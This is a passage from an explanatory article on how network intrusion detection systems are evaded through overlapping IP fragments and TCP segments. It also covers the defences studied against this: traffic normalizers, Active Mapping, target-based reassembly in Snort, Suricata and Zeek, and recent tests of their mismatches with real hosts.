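| Candidates | `n` or `r` | `i` or `o` | `c` or `o` | `e` or `t` |

With two candidates at each of four positions, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible strings:

- `nice`, `nict`, `nioe`, `niot`
- `noce`, `noct`, `nooe`, `noot`
- `rice`, `rict`, `rioe`, `riot`
- `roce`, `roct`, `rooe`, `root`

The string that matters most is `root`, the name of the Unix administrator account. The other 15 are harmless, but the monitor cannot determine from the packets which string the end host will read.

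Uncertainty about the host's policy alone would not make all 16 strings possible. If every packet reached the host, a host that always kept the first version of each letter would read `noct`, and one that always kept the last would read `rioe`. The monitor could keep one record for each known policy, however many conflicts the attacker added.

But the attacker can also use low time-to-live values to choose which packets reach the host. The four choices are then independent, so any of the 16 strings is possible.

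If each of *n* positions has two candidates, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible strings. Ten positions produce 1,024, and forty produce more than a trillion. The attacker needs to send only two packets for each position, but every new conflict doubles the number of records the monitor must keep. Handley and colleagues warned that this would quickly exhaust the monitor's resources, and that a burst of faulty but harmless traffic could have the same effect. The same research group later called the method "fundamentally limited" in a post on the IDS mailing list.

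A monitor searching for a single word could avoid listing every string. To find `root`, it could check whether `r` is a candidate at position 1, `o` at positions 2 and 3, and `t` at position 4. These four checks show that `root` is possible, but not that the host read `root` rather than `nice`. They are also less useful for following the rest of the session, because the same command may be harmless from an ordinary user and dangerous from an administrator. The monitor would still need to keep different records for different logins.

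If the choices are independent, the number of possible messages is the number of different candidates at each position, multiplied together. When no pieces conflict, every position has one candidate, so only one message is possible, no matter how many pieces there are, what order they arrive in, or how often the sender repeats them. Once all the pieces have arrived, a monitor can reconstruct that message without knowing the end host's reassembly policy. Six of the seven fragmentation tests in 1998 had no conflicting pieces, so better programming was enough to pass them.

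A single conflict between two versions of a piece creates two possible messages, and better programming cannot reduce them to one. The correct message depends on the end host, so either the monitor has to be matched to how that host resolves conflicts, or something else has to remove the conflict before the traffic arrives.

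## Can traffic be rewritten so that it has only one reading?

*Network Intrusion Detection* describes a normalizer, a device that sits between the internet and a site's own network and rewrites incoming packets so that they have only one reading. The monitor is on the inner side, so both it and the end host receive the rewritten packets. Unlike a firewall, which restricts the services outsiders can reach, a normalizer mostly lets traffic through.

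In the earlier example, conflicting copies of four letters left 16 possible strings, including `nice` and `root`. A normalizer can keep the first version of each letter and write it over any later version. The attacker can still use low time-to-live values to choose which copies reach the host, but all copies of a letter are now the same, so the monitor and the host both read `noct`. That may not be a string anyone meant to send, but a correctly working TCP program never sends two versions of the same byte, so there was no legitimate message to preserve.

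Watson, Smart and colleagues developed a similar device at the same time and described it in *Protocol Scrubbing* (2004). Their scrubber also writes the original data over a retransmission. After the host acknowledges some data, the scrubber deletes its copy and removes those bytes from any later packet. If a segment arrives beyond a gap, the scrubber discards it, and the sender has to transmit it again. The host therefore never holds two versions of the bytes beyond a gap, which is the case the TCP standard leaves open. The disadvantage is that senders have to retransmit more data whenever the network delivers packets out of order.

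Watson and colleagues also used scrubbing to hide the small differences in behaviour that reveal a computer's operating system. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn which reassembly policy a host uses.

### Going through the headers

Handley and colleagues wanted to find every ambiguity, including those no attacker had used yet. They went through the headers of IP, TCP, UDP and ICMP (the protocol for network error reports and tests). For each field, they considered what its values mean, how an attacker could exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and how the change would affect legitimate communication. They did not cover application protocols, because a normalizer can't track the state of every program on every host.

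The table gives some of their results for IP.

| Field | Ambiguity | Change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | If the packet's actual length is different, hosts may disagree about where it ends. | Trim extra bytes; drop packets that are too short. | None, since the packet is malformed. |
| Reserved flag | The flag must be 0, and some systems may discard a packet where it is 1. | Set it to 0. | None at present. |
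| Header checksum | A faulty host might accept a packet with a wrong checksum. | Drop the packet. | Normally none. |
| Priority bits | A router inside the site may use them to decide which packets to drop. | Set them to 0 if the site does not use them. | None, unless the site does use them. |
| IP options | They can change how a host interprets a packet. | Remove them. | Some tools for diagnosing connection problems stop working. |

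Some of these changes also make the monitor's work easier. Monitors such as RealSecure and NFR, which accepted packets with wrong checksums in 1998, would not need to verify checksums if a normalizer dropped those packets first.

Handley and colleagues recommended making every change they knew how to make correctly, even where they knew of no attack. For example, receivers ignore the padding after the IP options, but the normalizer sets it to zero anyway. They reasoned that they had probably overlooked some attacks, and that a normalizer could still stop one by removing the freedom the attack depended on. They also tried to leave room for new uses of the protocols. If a normalizer dropped every packet whose reserved flag is 1, and a later standard gave the flag a meaning, connections that used it would fail. If the normalizer only clears the flag, those connections continue without the new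 feature.

### Four changes to legitimate traffic

Malformed packets are the easiest to rewrite, because changing them rarely harms anyone. Fragments, low time-to-live values, "don't fragment" flags and retransmissions are harder to rewrite safely, because they are legal and ordinary programs use them.

The normalizer reassembles fragments itself. It holds the pieces until the packet is complete, settles any conflict and forwards the whole packet. If the packet is too large for the internal network, the normalizer cuts it into new fragments that do not overlap. In the example of the two shop notices, the host would receive only one version, so its own reassembly policy would not matter. Handley and colleagues thought this would not harm communication, since the standards permit routers to reassemble packets, though routers seldom do. But the normalizer needs memory to hold unfinished packets,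 and an attacker can try to use up that memory.

If a packet has a low time-to-live value, the monitor may be unable to determine whether it will reach the end host. Handley and colleagues considered having the monitor measure how many routers lie on the way to each host, but this requires a lot of state at a large site, and routes can change. The monitor could also watch for the error messages that routers send when a packet expires, but routers usually limit how many they send. The normalizer instead raises any low value to a minimum greater than the longest path inside the site. If the end host is four routers away, a packet that arrives with a value of 3 might leave with 10, which is enough to reach it.

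Raising time-to-live values breaks traceroute, a program that finds the routers along a path. Traceroute sends packets with values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each router that discards one returns an error message that reveals its address. After the normalizer raises the values, the packets no longer expire inside the site, so traceroute can't find the routers there. Handley and colleagues also warned of a more serious danger when misconfigured routers send packets in a loop. One purpose of the time-to-live field is to stop these packets from circling forever, but if the loop passes through the normalizer, they get a new value on every round and can use up the network's capacity.

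The "don't fragment" flag causes a similar problem when a link inside the site carries only small packets. The normalizer clears the flag, so the router fragments a large packet instead of discarding it. But senders need the flag for path MTU discovery, which finds the largest packet that every link will carry. They set the flag on large packets and send smaller ones if a router reports discarding a packet. With the flag cleared, the sender gets no report and keeps sending packets that routers must fragment. This adds work for the router and the host, and if one fragment is lost, the whole packet is lost. Handley and colleagues thought the effect would not be serious on many networks.

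The normalizer stores each TCP segment's data until the host acknowledges it. If the sender retransmits that data, the normalizer compares the two versions and replaces any bytes that differ with the originals.

A normalizer that stores unacknowledged segments needs a lot of memory, because a fast link can carry a great deal of data that hosts have not yet acknowledged. It could save space by storing only a hash of each segment, a short value computed from the segment's contents. When a segment arrives again, the normalizer hashes the new copy and compares the two values. This works only if both copies start and end at the same bytes. Suppose a sender first transmits bytes 1001 to 1007 and 1008 to 1015 in separate segments, then sends all 15 bytes in one segment. The normalizer has no single hash to compare with that of the new segment.

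Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008), in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, found that 20–30% of the retransmissions in their recorded traffic did not have the same boundaries as the original segments. A normalizer that simply compared hashes could not check any of these. Their design, RoboNorm, also stores only hashes, but it can detect every inconsistent retransmission, and it needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory of a normalizer that stores all unacknowledged data. Because the original data can't be recovered from a hash, a normalizer that stores only hashes can detect and block a conflicting copy but can't replace it with the original.

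### Checking whether a connection has ended

A normalizer keeps state for each open connection and needs to discard it when the connection ends. Usually each host signals that it has finished, and the other acknowledges the signal. TCP can also end a connection abruptly with a reset, which the receiver does not acknowledge. A reset may get lost or expire on the way, or the receiver may reject it under rules that differ between operating systems.

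If the normalizer discards a connection's state after a reset that the host never accepted, an attacker can continue the connection, and the monitor will lack the sequence numbers and other information it needs to interpret the traffic. If the normalizer ignores resets, its memory gradually fills with dead connections, because resets are common in ordinary traffic.

Handley and colleagues solved this with a method they called reliable resets:

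1. The normalizer forwards the reset to the host but keeps its own state.
2. It then sends the host a keep-alive, which is an acknowledgement packet without data. The packet's sequence number is just below the next byte the host expects.
3. The TCP standard requires the host to answer. If the connection is still open, the host sends an acknowledgement. If the connection has closed, the host sends a reset.
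4. The normalizer discards its state only if it sees a reset from the host.

If the keep-alive or the answer gets lost, the normalizer may keep state it does not need, but it does not discard the state of an open connection. The method fails if both ends of the connection work together against the normalizer, but they could then hide their communication anyway, for example by encrypting it.

### Restarting the normalizer

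A normalizer that has just started receives packets from connections that opened before it started. Handley and colleagues called this the cold start problem and expected it to occur regularly. Operators restart normalizers to change their settings or recover memory, and an attacker may be able to force a restart by exploiting a bug. An attacker can also keep a connection open and wait for a restart.

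The scrubber required every connection to begin with a handshake, so, according to Handley and colleagues, restarting it would cut off all the connections in progress. But if a normalizer accepted every unfamiliar packet as part of a real connection, an attacker could send packets for connections that did not exist, and the normalizer would store state for each one.

The keep-alive method helps here too, if the normalizer sits between a trusted network and an untrusted one. When an unfamiliar packet comes from the trusted side, the normalizer creates state for the connection. When one comes from the untrusted side, the normalizer removes the data, lowers the sequence number by one and forwards the result to the host as a keep-alive, without storing anything. If the connection exists, the host replies with an acknowledgement, and the normalizer creates the state because this reply comes from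 the trusted side. If the connection does not exist, the host sends a reset or does not reply. The sender of a real packet receives no acknowledgement for the removed data, so it sends the data again.

This does not recover all the information the normalizer needs. The window field in the TCP header has 16 bits, so by itself it can describe a window of at most 65,535 bytes. During the handshake, the two ends can set up a larger window by multiplying the field by a power of two. Later packets do not repeat this factor, so a normalizer that missed the handshake can't always determine whether data falls within the window, and thus whether the host will accept it.

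Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to work out the window scale factor after a restart. They suggested either storing it where it would survive the restart or removing the window scale option from every handshake so that no connection could use it. Removing the option can slow connections over long distances. If an acknowledgement takes a tenth of a second to come back, a sender limited to 65,535 unacknowledged bytes can't send more than about 5.2 megabits per second, however fast the link is.

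### An ambiguity that a normalizer cannot remove

TCP lets a sender mark part of a stream as urgent. In an example from Handley and colleagues, the sender transmits `robot` and marks the `b`. The receiving program reads either `robot` or `root`, depending on one of its settings. Both readings are valid, and nothing in the packets shows which setting the program uses. A normalizer that chose one reading would sometimes damage a legitimate message.

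Handley and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice. In all the protocols they knew, the setting stayed the same for the whole connection, so a monitor could follow both readings with only two records, as in the BACKSPACE and DELETE example. Suricata lets the administrator choose whether to drop urgent data, keep it in the stream or treat it as separate.

### How well the first normalizer worked

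Handley and colleagues identified 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, 2 for UDP and 9 for ICMP. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them. To test a normalization, they edited recorded traffic to create the anomaly, ran it through norm and inspected the output, then ran the output through norm again to check that it made no further changes. These tests showed that norm altered packets as its designers intended, but did not measure how many more attacks a monitor would catch with norm in front of it.

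Handley and colleagues tested speed on a PC with a 1.1 GHz processor, using 100,000 packets recorded on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link. Most of the packets were TCP, and the average size was 491 bytes. In the fragment tests, they split almost every packet into very small pieces and shuffled the pieces, so the table gives the rate of reassembled packets.

| Test | Packets per second |
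|---|---|
| Copying packets without checking them | 727,270 |
| All checks on | 101,000 |
| All checks on, every TCP packet sent twice | 60,220 |
| Tiny fragments, shuffled over intervals of 100 | 9,989 |
| Tiny fragments, shuffled over intervals of 2,000 | 4,829 |

The result for ordinary traffic, 101,000 packets per second, equals 397 megabits per second. But norm read the packets from one area of memory and wrote them to another, so the test left out the work of receiving packets from a network and sending them on. That work is slow for a program running outside the operating system's kernel, as norm did. Handley and colleagues argued that it would be much faster inside the kernel, since another group's routing software had forwarded 333,000 small packets per second on a slower processor. They had not built a kernel version, but they estimated that one could handle a link carrying 100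 megabits per second in each direction.

In the fragment tests, even with the milder shuffling, norm produced only about a tenth as many packets per second as it did with ordinary traffic. Handley and colleagues accepted that a normalizer would have to discard some fragments under a severe attack using such fragments.

### Normalization in current products

A normalizer in front of a monitor protects it only from ambiguous traffic that comes from outside. If a computer inside the site attacks someone else, its packets reach the monitor before the normalizer. Handley and colleagues suggested placing a second normalizer on the monitor's other side or building the monitor into the normalizer. Snort and Suricata can now combine the two, rewriting and inspecting traffic in one inline program.

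According to *IPS Concept*, a Suricata documentation page on its inline mode, Suricata accepts the first version of any overlapping TCP data. If a later version differs, Suricata rewrites the packet to match the first. It also inspects new data immediately, along with earlier data from the same stream, whereas in passive mode it waits until the receiver has acknowledged the data. Inline inspection can be slower because Suricata may scan the same bytes several times.

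Unlike the scrubber, which discards segments that arrive out of order, Suricata forwards packets in whatever order they come, according to a reply in *Stream reassembly depth*, a discussion on Suricata's forum. Suricata keeps the data from each segment until the receiver acknowledges it, partly to check whether a retransmission differs.

Snort gained inline normalization in version 2.9.0 to make it less likely to misjudge how end hosts would behave, according to Cisco Talos' *Inline Normalization with Snort 2.9.0*. Cisco's *Snort 3 Inspector Reference* lists 23 settings for the current version's normalizer. They include clearing the "don't fragment" flag and removing data from the first packet of a handshake, where two of the four products missed it in 1998. The only setting on by default keeps retransmitted data consistent and drops any segment that Snort cannot reassemble properly.

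Zeek only observes traffic, so it can't rewrite it. *TCP normalization and reassembly decision* (Shuai), a question to Zeek's developers, quotes a source code comment in which a programmer wrote that an inconsistent retransmission during the handshake could fool Zeek.

### Who bears the cost

Most of the traffic that a normalizer changes is not part of an attack. In the test with the Berkeley recording, norm made 112,308 changes to 100,000 packets. Only 757 were to TCP, and most of the rest were simple changes to IP headers, such as raising the time-to-live value or clearing the "don't fragment" flag.

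Handley and colleagues accepted this drawback. They argued that each site should decide which changes to make, depending on its users, its need for speed and the attacks it expects, so they made most of norm's changes optional. They also warned that people often undervalue the long-term benefit of leaving protocols intact and may give it up for a short-term gain.

A site may find it hard to weigh these drawbacks in advance, because some legitimate programs break the rules. Handley and colleagues expected no harm from dropping fragments that carry the "don't fragment" flag, since such packets are illegal. But according to the firewall guide for DragonFly BSD, a Unix-like operating system, some computers send these packets when they use NFS, a file-sharing protocol. The firewall's normalizer rejects them unless the administrator configures it to clear the flag first. Some multiplayer games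 also have trouble connecting through it. The guide still strongly recommends normalizing all packets except in such unusual cases.

Default settings in current products tend to favour changes that do not affect correctly working programs. The firewall OPNsense reassembles fragments by default but makes raising the time-to-live value and clearing the "don't fragment" flag optional. Snort by default protects retransmissions and does not clear the flag. These defaults deal with conflicting data, but a monitor may still be unable to tell whether a packet will reach its destination. If a site leaves those header fields unchanged, its monitor needs information about how the site's own routers and hosts will treat each packet.

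## Can the detection system learn how each computer reads the pieces?

A passive monitor cannot test how a host treats unusual packets, but another machine at the same site can run the tests and pass on the results. Shankar and Paxson, the researchers behind the six-fragment test, proposed this in 2003 and called it Active Mapping. Unlike normalization, it does not change the traffic.

### Active Mapping

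A separate machine, the mapper, probes each host on the network. It can count the routers on the way by sending packets with different time-to-live values and seeing which ones arrive. It can find the largest packet the path will carry by sending packets of different sizes with the "don't fragment" flag set. It finds the host's reassembly policy by sending overlapping pieces that contain conflicting data and checking the reply to see which version the host kept.

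The monitor receives the results as a table with a profile of each host. For two hosts, the table might look like this:

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Routers beyond the monitor | 4 | 2 |
| Largest packet the path carries | 1,500 bytes | 1,400 bytes |
| Policy for overlapping fragments | First | Last |

Suppose the two conflicting fragments about the shop pass the monitor with a time-to-live of 3. If they are addressed to host A, they will expire before arriving, so the monitor can ignore them. If they are addressed to host B, they will arrive, so the monitor should read `The shop is shut today`, because B keeps the later data. With a time-to-live of 10, they would also reach A, which would read `The shop is open today`.

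Shankar and Paxson built a prototype, modified a monitor to use the profiles, and tried the method on about 6,700 hosts. Policies varied widely between operating systems, so a monitor with any single fixed policy would have misread conflicting pieces sent to some of these hosts. The method added very little to the monitor's work, because the mapper probes the hosts in advance and the monitor only looks up a profile. The method also doesn't rewrite the traffic, so tools such as traceroute keep working.

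The method depends on three assumptions. The network has to stay much the same between mappings, or the monitor will count packets as delivered when they expired on a longer route. The attacker has to be outside the network, because a computer inside it may reach the host by a path that the mapper did not measure. Each host has to treat the same packets the same way every time. Even a correct profile cannot predict temporary conditions, such as a host running out of memory.

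### Policies for each operating system

Snort's developers adopted a simpler version of the idea, called target-based reassembly. Novak (2005) and Novak and Sturges (2007) tested how the operating systems of the time joined overlapping fragments and segments. Snort and Suricata each offer policies taken from those tests, and the administrator assigns one to each address on the network.

In this scheme, the administrator enters the operating system, and the monitor treats every host that runs it like the one Novak and Sturges tested, so nobody has to probe the individual hosts. However, the entry may name the wrong system, or the operating system may have changed since the test.

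Zeek could once use the results of Active Mapping, but by 2011 its developers no longer supported this. According to Aubard and colleagues, Zeek now has a single reassembly policy and can raise an alert when overlapping data conflict.

### Why the tables go out of date

In the University of Tokyo master's thesis *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network*, Estrada (2011) ran Zeek, then called Bro, and Snort on traffic recorded at the university's main internet link during one night in 2009. Snort could hold a policy for each host, but Estrada judged a table of these policies unmanageable on a network of this size.

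One reason was that a device performing network address translation (NAT) lets many computers share one public address, so a single row of the table may stand for machines with several operating systems. The other reason was that many networks use the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP), which assigns an address to a computer temporarily and may later assign it to a different one. Between 3,200 and 7,400 addresses were usually active in any ten minutes of the recording, and no one could tell Estrada how many computers the university's network contained. In the end, Estrada had Snort treat every host as a Windows computer.

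Aubard and colleagues suggest that a monitor could fill in the table automatically by fingerprinting, or inferring a computer's operating system from small details of its packets. They also suggest choosing a policy for each connection instead of each address, which would help when computers share an address. In their second study of 2025, they assumed that most sites do neither. They tested how well the monitors' default policies matched current systems because they thought this was closest to real use.

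Software updates can also make a correct table wrong. The second study compared operating system versions from the previous ten years and found that five of the six families had changed at least one policy. The largest change was in Debian, a version of Linux. Debian 8 and Debian 9 gave the same result in only 44% of the tests with IPv4 fragments, though they agreed in 99% of the TCP tests. A Windows build released in October 2022 changed how the system handles IPv6 fragments. The change affected fewer than 2% of the tests, but it came within existing versions of Windows, so a table that listed a host as "Windows 10" would have become slightly wrong even though the host was still running Windows 10.

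Even the correct operating system and version may not be enough to predict how a host reassembles fragments. Aubard and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Solaris treated some fragments differently depending on whether their built-in firewall was on. On FreeBSD computers with less than a gigabyte of memory, the results changed from one run to the next, which breaks the assumption that each host is consistent. A mapper that probed the host would detect the firewall's effect, but it could not reliably profile a host whose behaviour varies.

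### An early tool for testing monitors

An administrator also needs a way to check whether the monitor handles ambiguous traffic properly. *A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience* (Juan, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that product makers published a great deal about speed but very little about evasion. The paper's open-source tool, idsprobe, starts with a recording of an ordinary connection that contains text matching one of the monitor's signatures. It makes altered copies, runs the monitor on each one and compares the output with the output for the original. It can also replay the copies over a real network.

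In a first trial, Juan and colleagues altered five original recordings in ten ways, from plain retransmission to conflicting fragments, and ran the 196 resulting recordings through Snort and Zeek. Both monitors found the text in every test without a real conflict. When two copies of the data disagreed, both found it only if the first copy to arrive contained the original text.

The monitors differed more in what they reported about the conflicts. Swapping two 16-bit values in the data leaves the checksum unchanged. Zeek reported a conflict in these cases and Snort did not. Snort also gave 60 warnings about a type of evasion that none of the recordings contained. A newer version stopped giving these false warnings but missed a conflicting retransmission that the older one had reported. These versions are long out of date, but the trial shows that updating a monitor can cause new mistakes,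 just as updating a host can.

This trial compared each monitor's results across recordings, but did not check whether the monitor read conflicting pieces as a real host would. Aubard and colleagues knew of no study that had compared monitors with real hosts on overlapping data since Ptacek and Newsham raised the problem in 1998.

### Nine ways for two pieces to overlap

To test every kind of overlap, Aubard and colleagues used Allen's interval algebra, a 1983 scheme for describing how two periods of time relate. It also works for positions in a message. Two intervals can relate in 13 ways. In four of them, the intervals don't overlap; either can come first, with or without a gap between them. A complete reassembly policy must cover the other nine, in which they do overlap.

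Earlier researchers had mostly written their tests by hand. Aubard and colleagues sorted eight such studies by Allen's relations and found that only three covered all nine types of overlap. Novak and Sturges's study was one of the three, although they had no formal method to prove that their tests were complete.

In the new tests, each piece contained its own 8-byte patterns, chosen so that the checksum would be valid whichever pieces the computer kept. Each computer tested ran a service that echoes data back to the sender, so its reply showed what it had read. To test the monitors, the researchers wrote a signature for each pattern and noted which alerts appeared. They tested recent and older versions of Windows, Debian, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Solaris.

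The table gives the results for pairs of IPv4 fragments, with each pair in its own packet. Piece A arrives before piece B. The positions are only examples of each relation. FreeBSD and OpenBSD gave the same results, so they share a column.

| Relation | A covers | B covers | Windows and Linux | FreeBSD and OpenBSD | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A equals B | 1–4 | 1–4 | keep B | keep B | keep B |
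| A starts B | 1–2 | 1–4 | keep B | keep B | keep B |
| B starts A | 1–4 | 1–2 | keep A | keep A | keep A |
| A lies inside B | 2–3 | 1–4 | keep B | keep B | keep B |
| B lies inside A | 1–4 | 2–3 | keep A | keep A | keep A |
| A finishes B | 3–4 | 1–4 | keep B | keep B | keep B |
| B finishes A | 1–4 | 3–4 | no packet | no packet | no packet |
| A overlaps the start of B | 1–4 | 3–6 | no packet | keep A | keep A |
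| A overlaps the end of B | 3–6 | 1–4 | no packet | keep B | keep A |

When one piece completely covered a shorter one, the systems nearly always kept the longer piece. The exception was the case where B finishes A, where no system delivered a packet. Aubard and colleagues think the systems may have dropped piece B, which was marked as the last fragment, leaving the packet incomplete. The systems differed only in the last two rows.

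The researchers also put all nine overlaps into one packet, as Novak had done in 2005. In this test, Windows and Linux ignored the overlapping fragments, a change from Novak's results. The other systems behaved as they had in 2005, but they handled three of the nine overlaps differently than when each pair was tested alone. A reassembly policy therefore depends partly on what else is in the packet. Aubard and colleagues advised the monitors' developers to use the results from pairs tested separately, because other pieces do not affect those results.

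TCP policies had changed much less. Windows always kept the older data, as it had in 2007, and only Linux had changed at all.

### How well the monitors matched

Aubard and colleagues then compared the operating systems with Suricata, Snort and Zeek, using the results for separate pairs. They gave Suricata and Snort the policy meant for each host, so the test assumed that an administrator had filled in the table perfectly. Four groups of operating systems and nine overlaps gave 36 comparisons for each monitor and protocol.

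| Protocol | Monitor | Mismatches out of 36 | Groups open to evasion | Groups open to insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | Suricata | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| IPv4 | Snort | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| IPv4 | Zeek | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| IPv6 | Suricata | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| IPv6 | Snort | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| IPv6 | Zeek | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| TCP | Suricata | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TCP | Snort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TCP | Zeek | 11 | 3 | 3 |

All three monitors made mistakes with every protocol, and an attacker needs only one mismatch, but some mistakes are more serious than others. In most of the IPv4 mismatches, the monitor joined pieces that the host would have thrown away. This allows what Aubard and colleagues call insertion, which wastes an analyst's time or might trigger a fault in the monitor but does not hide a real attack. In these tests, Snort was not vulnerable to evasion through IP fragments.

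The two monitors with a policy for each host did much better on TCP than Zeek, which always kept the older data and so matched only Windows. This is good evidence that target-based reassembly works where the policies are still accurate. Zeek had 28 mismatches on IPv6 because it used the same rule there, while most systems keep the newer data in several of the nine cases.

### Three overlapping pieces

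The second study extended the tests to three pieces with a tool called PYROLYSE. Three pieces form three pairs, and each pair can be in any of 13 relations, which gives 13<sup>3</sup> = 2,197 combinations. Most of these are impossible. For instance, if A comes before B and B comes before C, C cannot come before A. Aubard and colleagues used a program to remove the impossible combinations, which left 409.

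They ran each case in several settings, because the first study had shown that neighbouring pieces matter. An extra piece could come before or after the others in the message, and could arrive before or after them. For IP, they also varied which fragment was marked as the last. Including the pairs, they ran 10,362 tests for IP and 4,642 for TCP.

The researchers tested 23 implementations, counting two versions of a system separately if they behaved differently. These included the three monitors, the usual operating systems, NetBSD, network software for small devices, and two network cards that handle TCP themselves. They found 15 different behaviours for IPv4, 14 for IPv6 and 14 for TCP. Even related systems had come to behave differently. The default TCP policy in Suricata and Snort is named after BSD, but it disagreed with FreeBSD in at most 4% of the tests and with NetBSD in 25 to 29%.

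Testing three pieces also exposed mistakes that testing pairs had not. The next table counts the TCP cases in which Suricata and Snort read the pieces differently from the host, again using the policy meant for that host.

| Host | Suricata, pairs | Suricata, three pieces (of 409) | Snort, pairs | Snort, three pieces (of 409) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Debian 12 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 15 |
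| Solaris 11.4 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 42 |

When a new piece arrives, Suricata and Snort compare it with each earlier piece in turn and apply the rule for pairs. Their result can differ from the host's if the host has already merged neighbouring segments, which some systems, apparently including Linux, do to save memory. Suppose a host keeps the newer data if two segments start at the same position, and the older data if the older segment starts first. The first segment covers position 1, the second covers position 2, and the third covers positions 2 and 3. The second and third start at the same position, so under the rule for pairs the host would use the third segment's data at position 2. But if the host has already merged the first two, it compares the third with a single segment that starts at position 1, and it keeps the older data.

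Aubard and colleagues wrote short algorithms that combined the rules for pairs with mechanisms such as merging. With these, they could fully explain how 25 of 61 implementations handled overlapping pieces, counting each protocol separately, but not the other 36. They concluded that monitors should keep using the rules for pairs but raise an alert whenever more than two pieces overlap. A person would then examine these hardest cases instead of relying on the monitor to predict what the host will read.

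### Errors and repairs

PYROLYSE also found eight programming errors, separate from the differences in policy. Three were in Suricata, two in OpenBSD, and one each in Snort and two small network programs, lwIP and mirage-tcpip. The most serious were in the monitors, Suricata and Snort. When three fragments overlapped, they sometimes left a gap in the reassembled packet, so a signature could not match anything in that part.

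Aubard and colleagues report that OpenBSD's developers fixed both of their errors, including one introduced in 2018 by a change meant to protect against denial of service. Suricata's developers fixed an error in the logs and partly fixed the other two. Snort's and lwIP's developers did not reply, and mirage-tcpip's were still looking into their error. So five of the eight errors were at least partly fixed by the time of the study.

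The researchers also reported their findings on policies to the monitors' developers four times between January 2024 and March 2025. After the first report, Suricata's developers corrected their default policy for IP fragments, and the fault was entered in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-32867. Zeek's developers acknowledged the results of the first study. None of the three teams answered the later reports, which included the findings on three pieces.

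### How often conflicting pieces occur

The danger in practice depends partly on how often conflicting overlaps occur in ordinary traffic. The rarer they are, the more practical it is to alert on every one, and the less a monitor's exact policy matters.

Irregular traffic is very common. In a ten-minute sample from the Tokyo recording, Estrada counted about 1.6 million connections and more than 88,000 events that Zeek flagged as odd. Over the whole night there were 62 types of oddity. Many probably had innocent causes. For example, Zeek reported 151,413 TCP packets with wrong checksums, and more than nine in ten of them involved port 20480. Web traffic usually uses port 80, and a program that reads the two bytes of that number in the wrong order gets 20480. Estrada suggested that such a bug, or perhaps online games, caused the packets.

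Conflicting fragments were much rarer. Zeek detected few on any of the university's three networks, apart from a burst during an attack that lasted under an hour. In the peak ten minutes, it reported 2,615 conflicts, 1,844 of which involved one outside address and one university address. Estrada identified the burst as an attempted denial of service, so it is not evidence that anyone was hiding an attack from the monitor.

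Estrada also ran Snort on a fifth of the data and got different results. More than 90% of Snort's reports concerned fragmentation. Estrada thought many might be false alarms and that the two programs' settings might explain the difference. Snort was indeed set to warn about fragments shorter than 100 bytes, which don't necessarily conflict with other fragments.

Juan and colleagues found the same disagreement when they ran Zeek and two versions of Snort on a full day of their Berkeley institute's traffic from March 2007. The programs agreed on hardly anything, and even the two versions of Snort differed. Zeek listed thousands of gaps in the data but only one inconsistent retransmission in 21 gigabytes of traffic.

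These counts suggest that conflicts are rare enough to make alerting on each one practical, at least if the monitor separates them from harmless overlaps. But the recordings are from 2007 and 2009, and each comes from one institution. Aubard and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how often overlapping pieces conflict in real traffic or how often the conflicts are innocent. The latest related work they could name was from 2008 and covered only some IPv4 fragments.

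There is also no count of real attacks that used these mismatches. The 2025 studies show that the attacks are possible in a laboratory, where every piece arrives as the sender intended. On the internet, some devices along the way drop or reassemble fragments, which can remove the overlap before it reaches the monitor or the host. The attacker also has to work out which policies the host and the monitor follow, and normally has to send the attack unencrypted. A capable attacker could meet these conditions for a chosen target, so a site that expects such an attacker has good reason to turn on alerts for conflicting data, whatever policies its table contains.

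## What does it cost to remember unfinished messages?

Most pieces of traffic on a real network don't conflict, but a monitor still has to store them until it can search the message they belong to, and its memory is limited. An attacker can try to use up that memory, or send the last piece after the monitor has discarded the others.

### What a monitor stores

A monitor that reassembles traffic holds each fragment until the rest of its packet arrives, and it holds TCP segments that lie beyond a gap until the gap is filled. It also keeps a record of every open connection, even when no data is waiting, because it needs the next expected sequence number in each direction.

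*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) presents reassembly hardware that fits each connection's record into 32 bytes. Of these, 23 hold the addresses, ports, sequence numbers and some bookkeeping, and 9 describe one gap and the data waiting beyond it. The waiting data itself can take up far more space.

| Stored for each connection | Bytes | 100 connections | 1 million connections |
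|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 32 | 3.2 KB | 32 MB |
| Record and 10 KB of waiting data | about 10,000 | 1 MB | 10 GB |
| Record and a full 65,535-byte window | about 65,600 | 6.6 MB | 66 GB |

A single computer with 100 open connections would need a few megabytes of memory at most, but a monitor for a whole site has to follow the connections of every computer there. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) reports that many makers of inline monitors advertised support for a million connections at once. The number is so large partly because a monitor has to keep idle connections in memory for a while, in case the rest of an attack arrives later. If traffic passes several monitors, each needs its own memory for the same connections.

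Ordinary traffic needs much less memory than the worst case in the table. Dharmapurikar and Paxson analysed seven traffic recordings from five sites, which had between 3,000 and about 50,000 computers. Between 2% and 19% of the connections had at least one gap. Most gaps lasted less than a hundredth of a second. A sender usually needs longer than that to replace a lost packet, so the missing packets had probably arrived out of order. The most data waiting at any moment was 560 KB, at the site with about 50,000 computers.

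These recordings are old, and the shorter ones probably underrepresent long connections because the analysis left out any connection already open at the start or still open at the end. Even so, the gap between 560 KB and several gigabytes is so wide that a monitor would need most of the larger amount only under attack.

### Filling the memory or waiting

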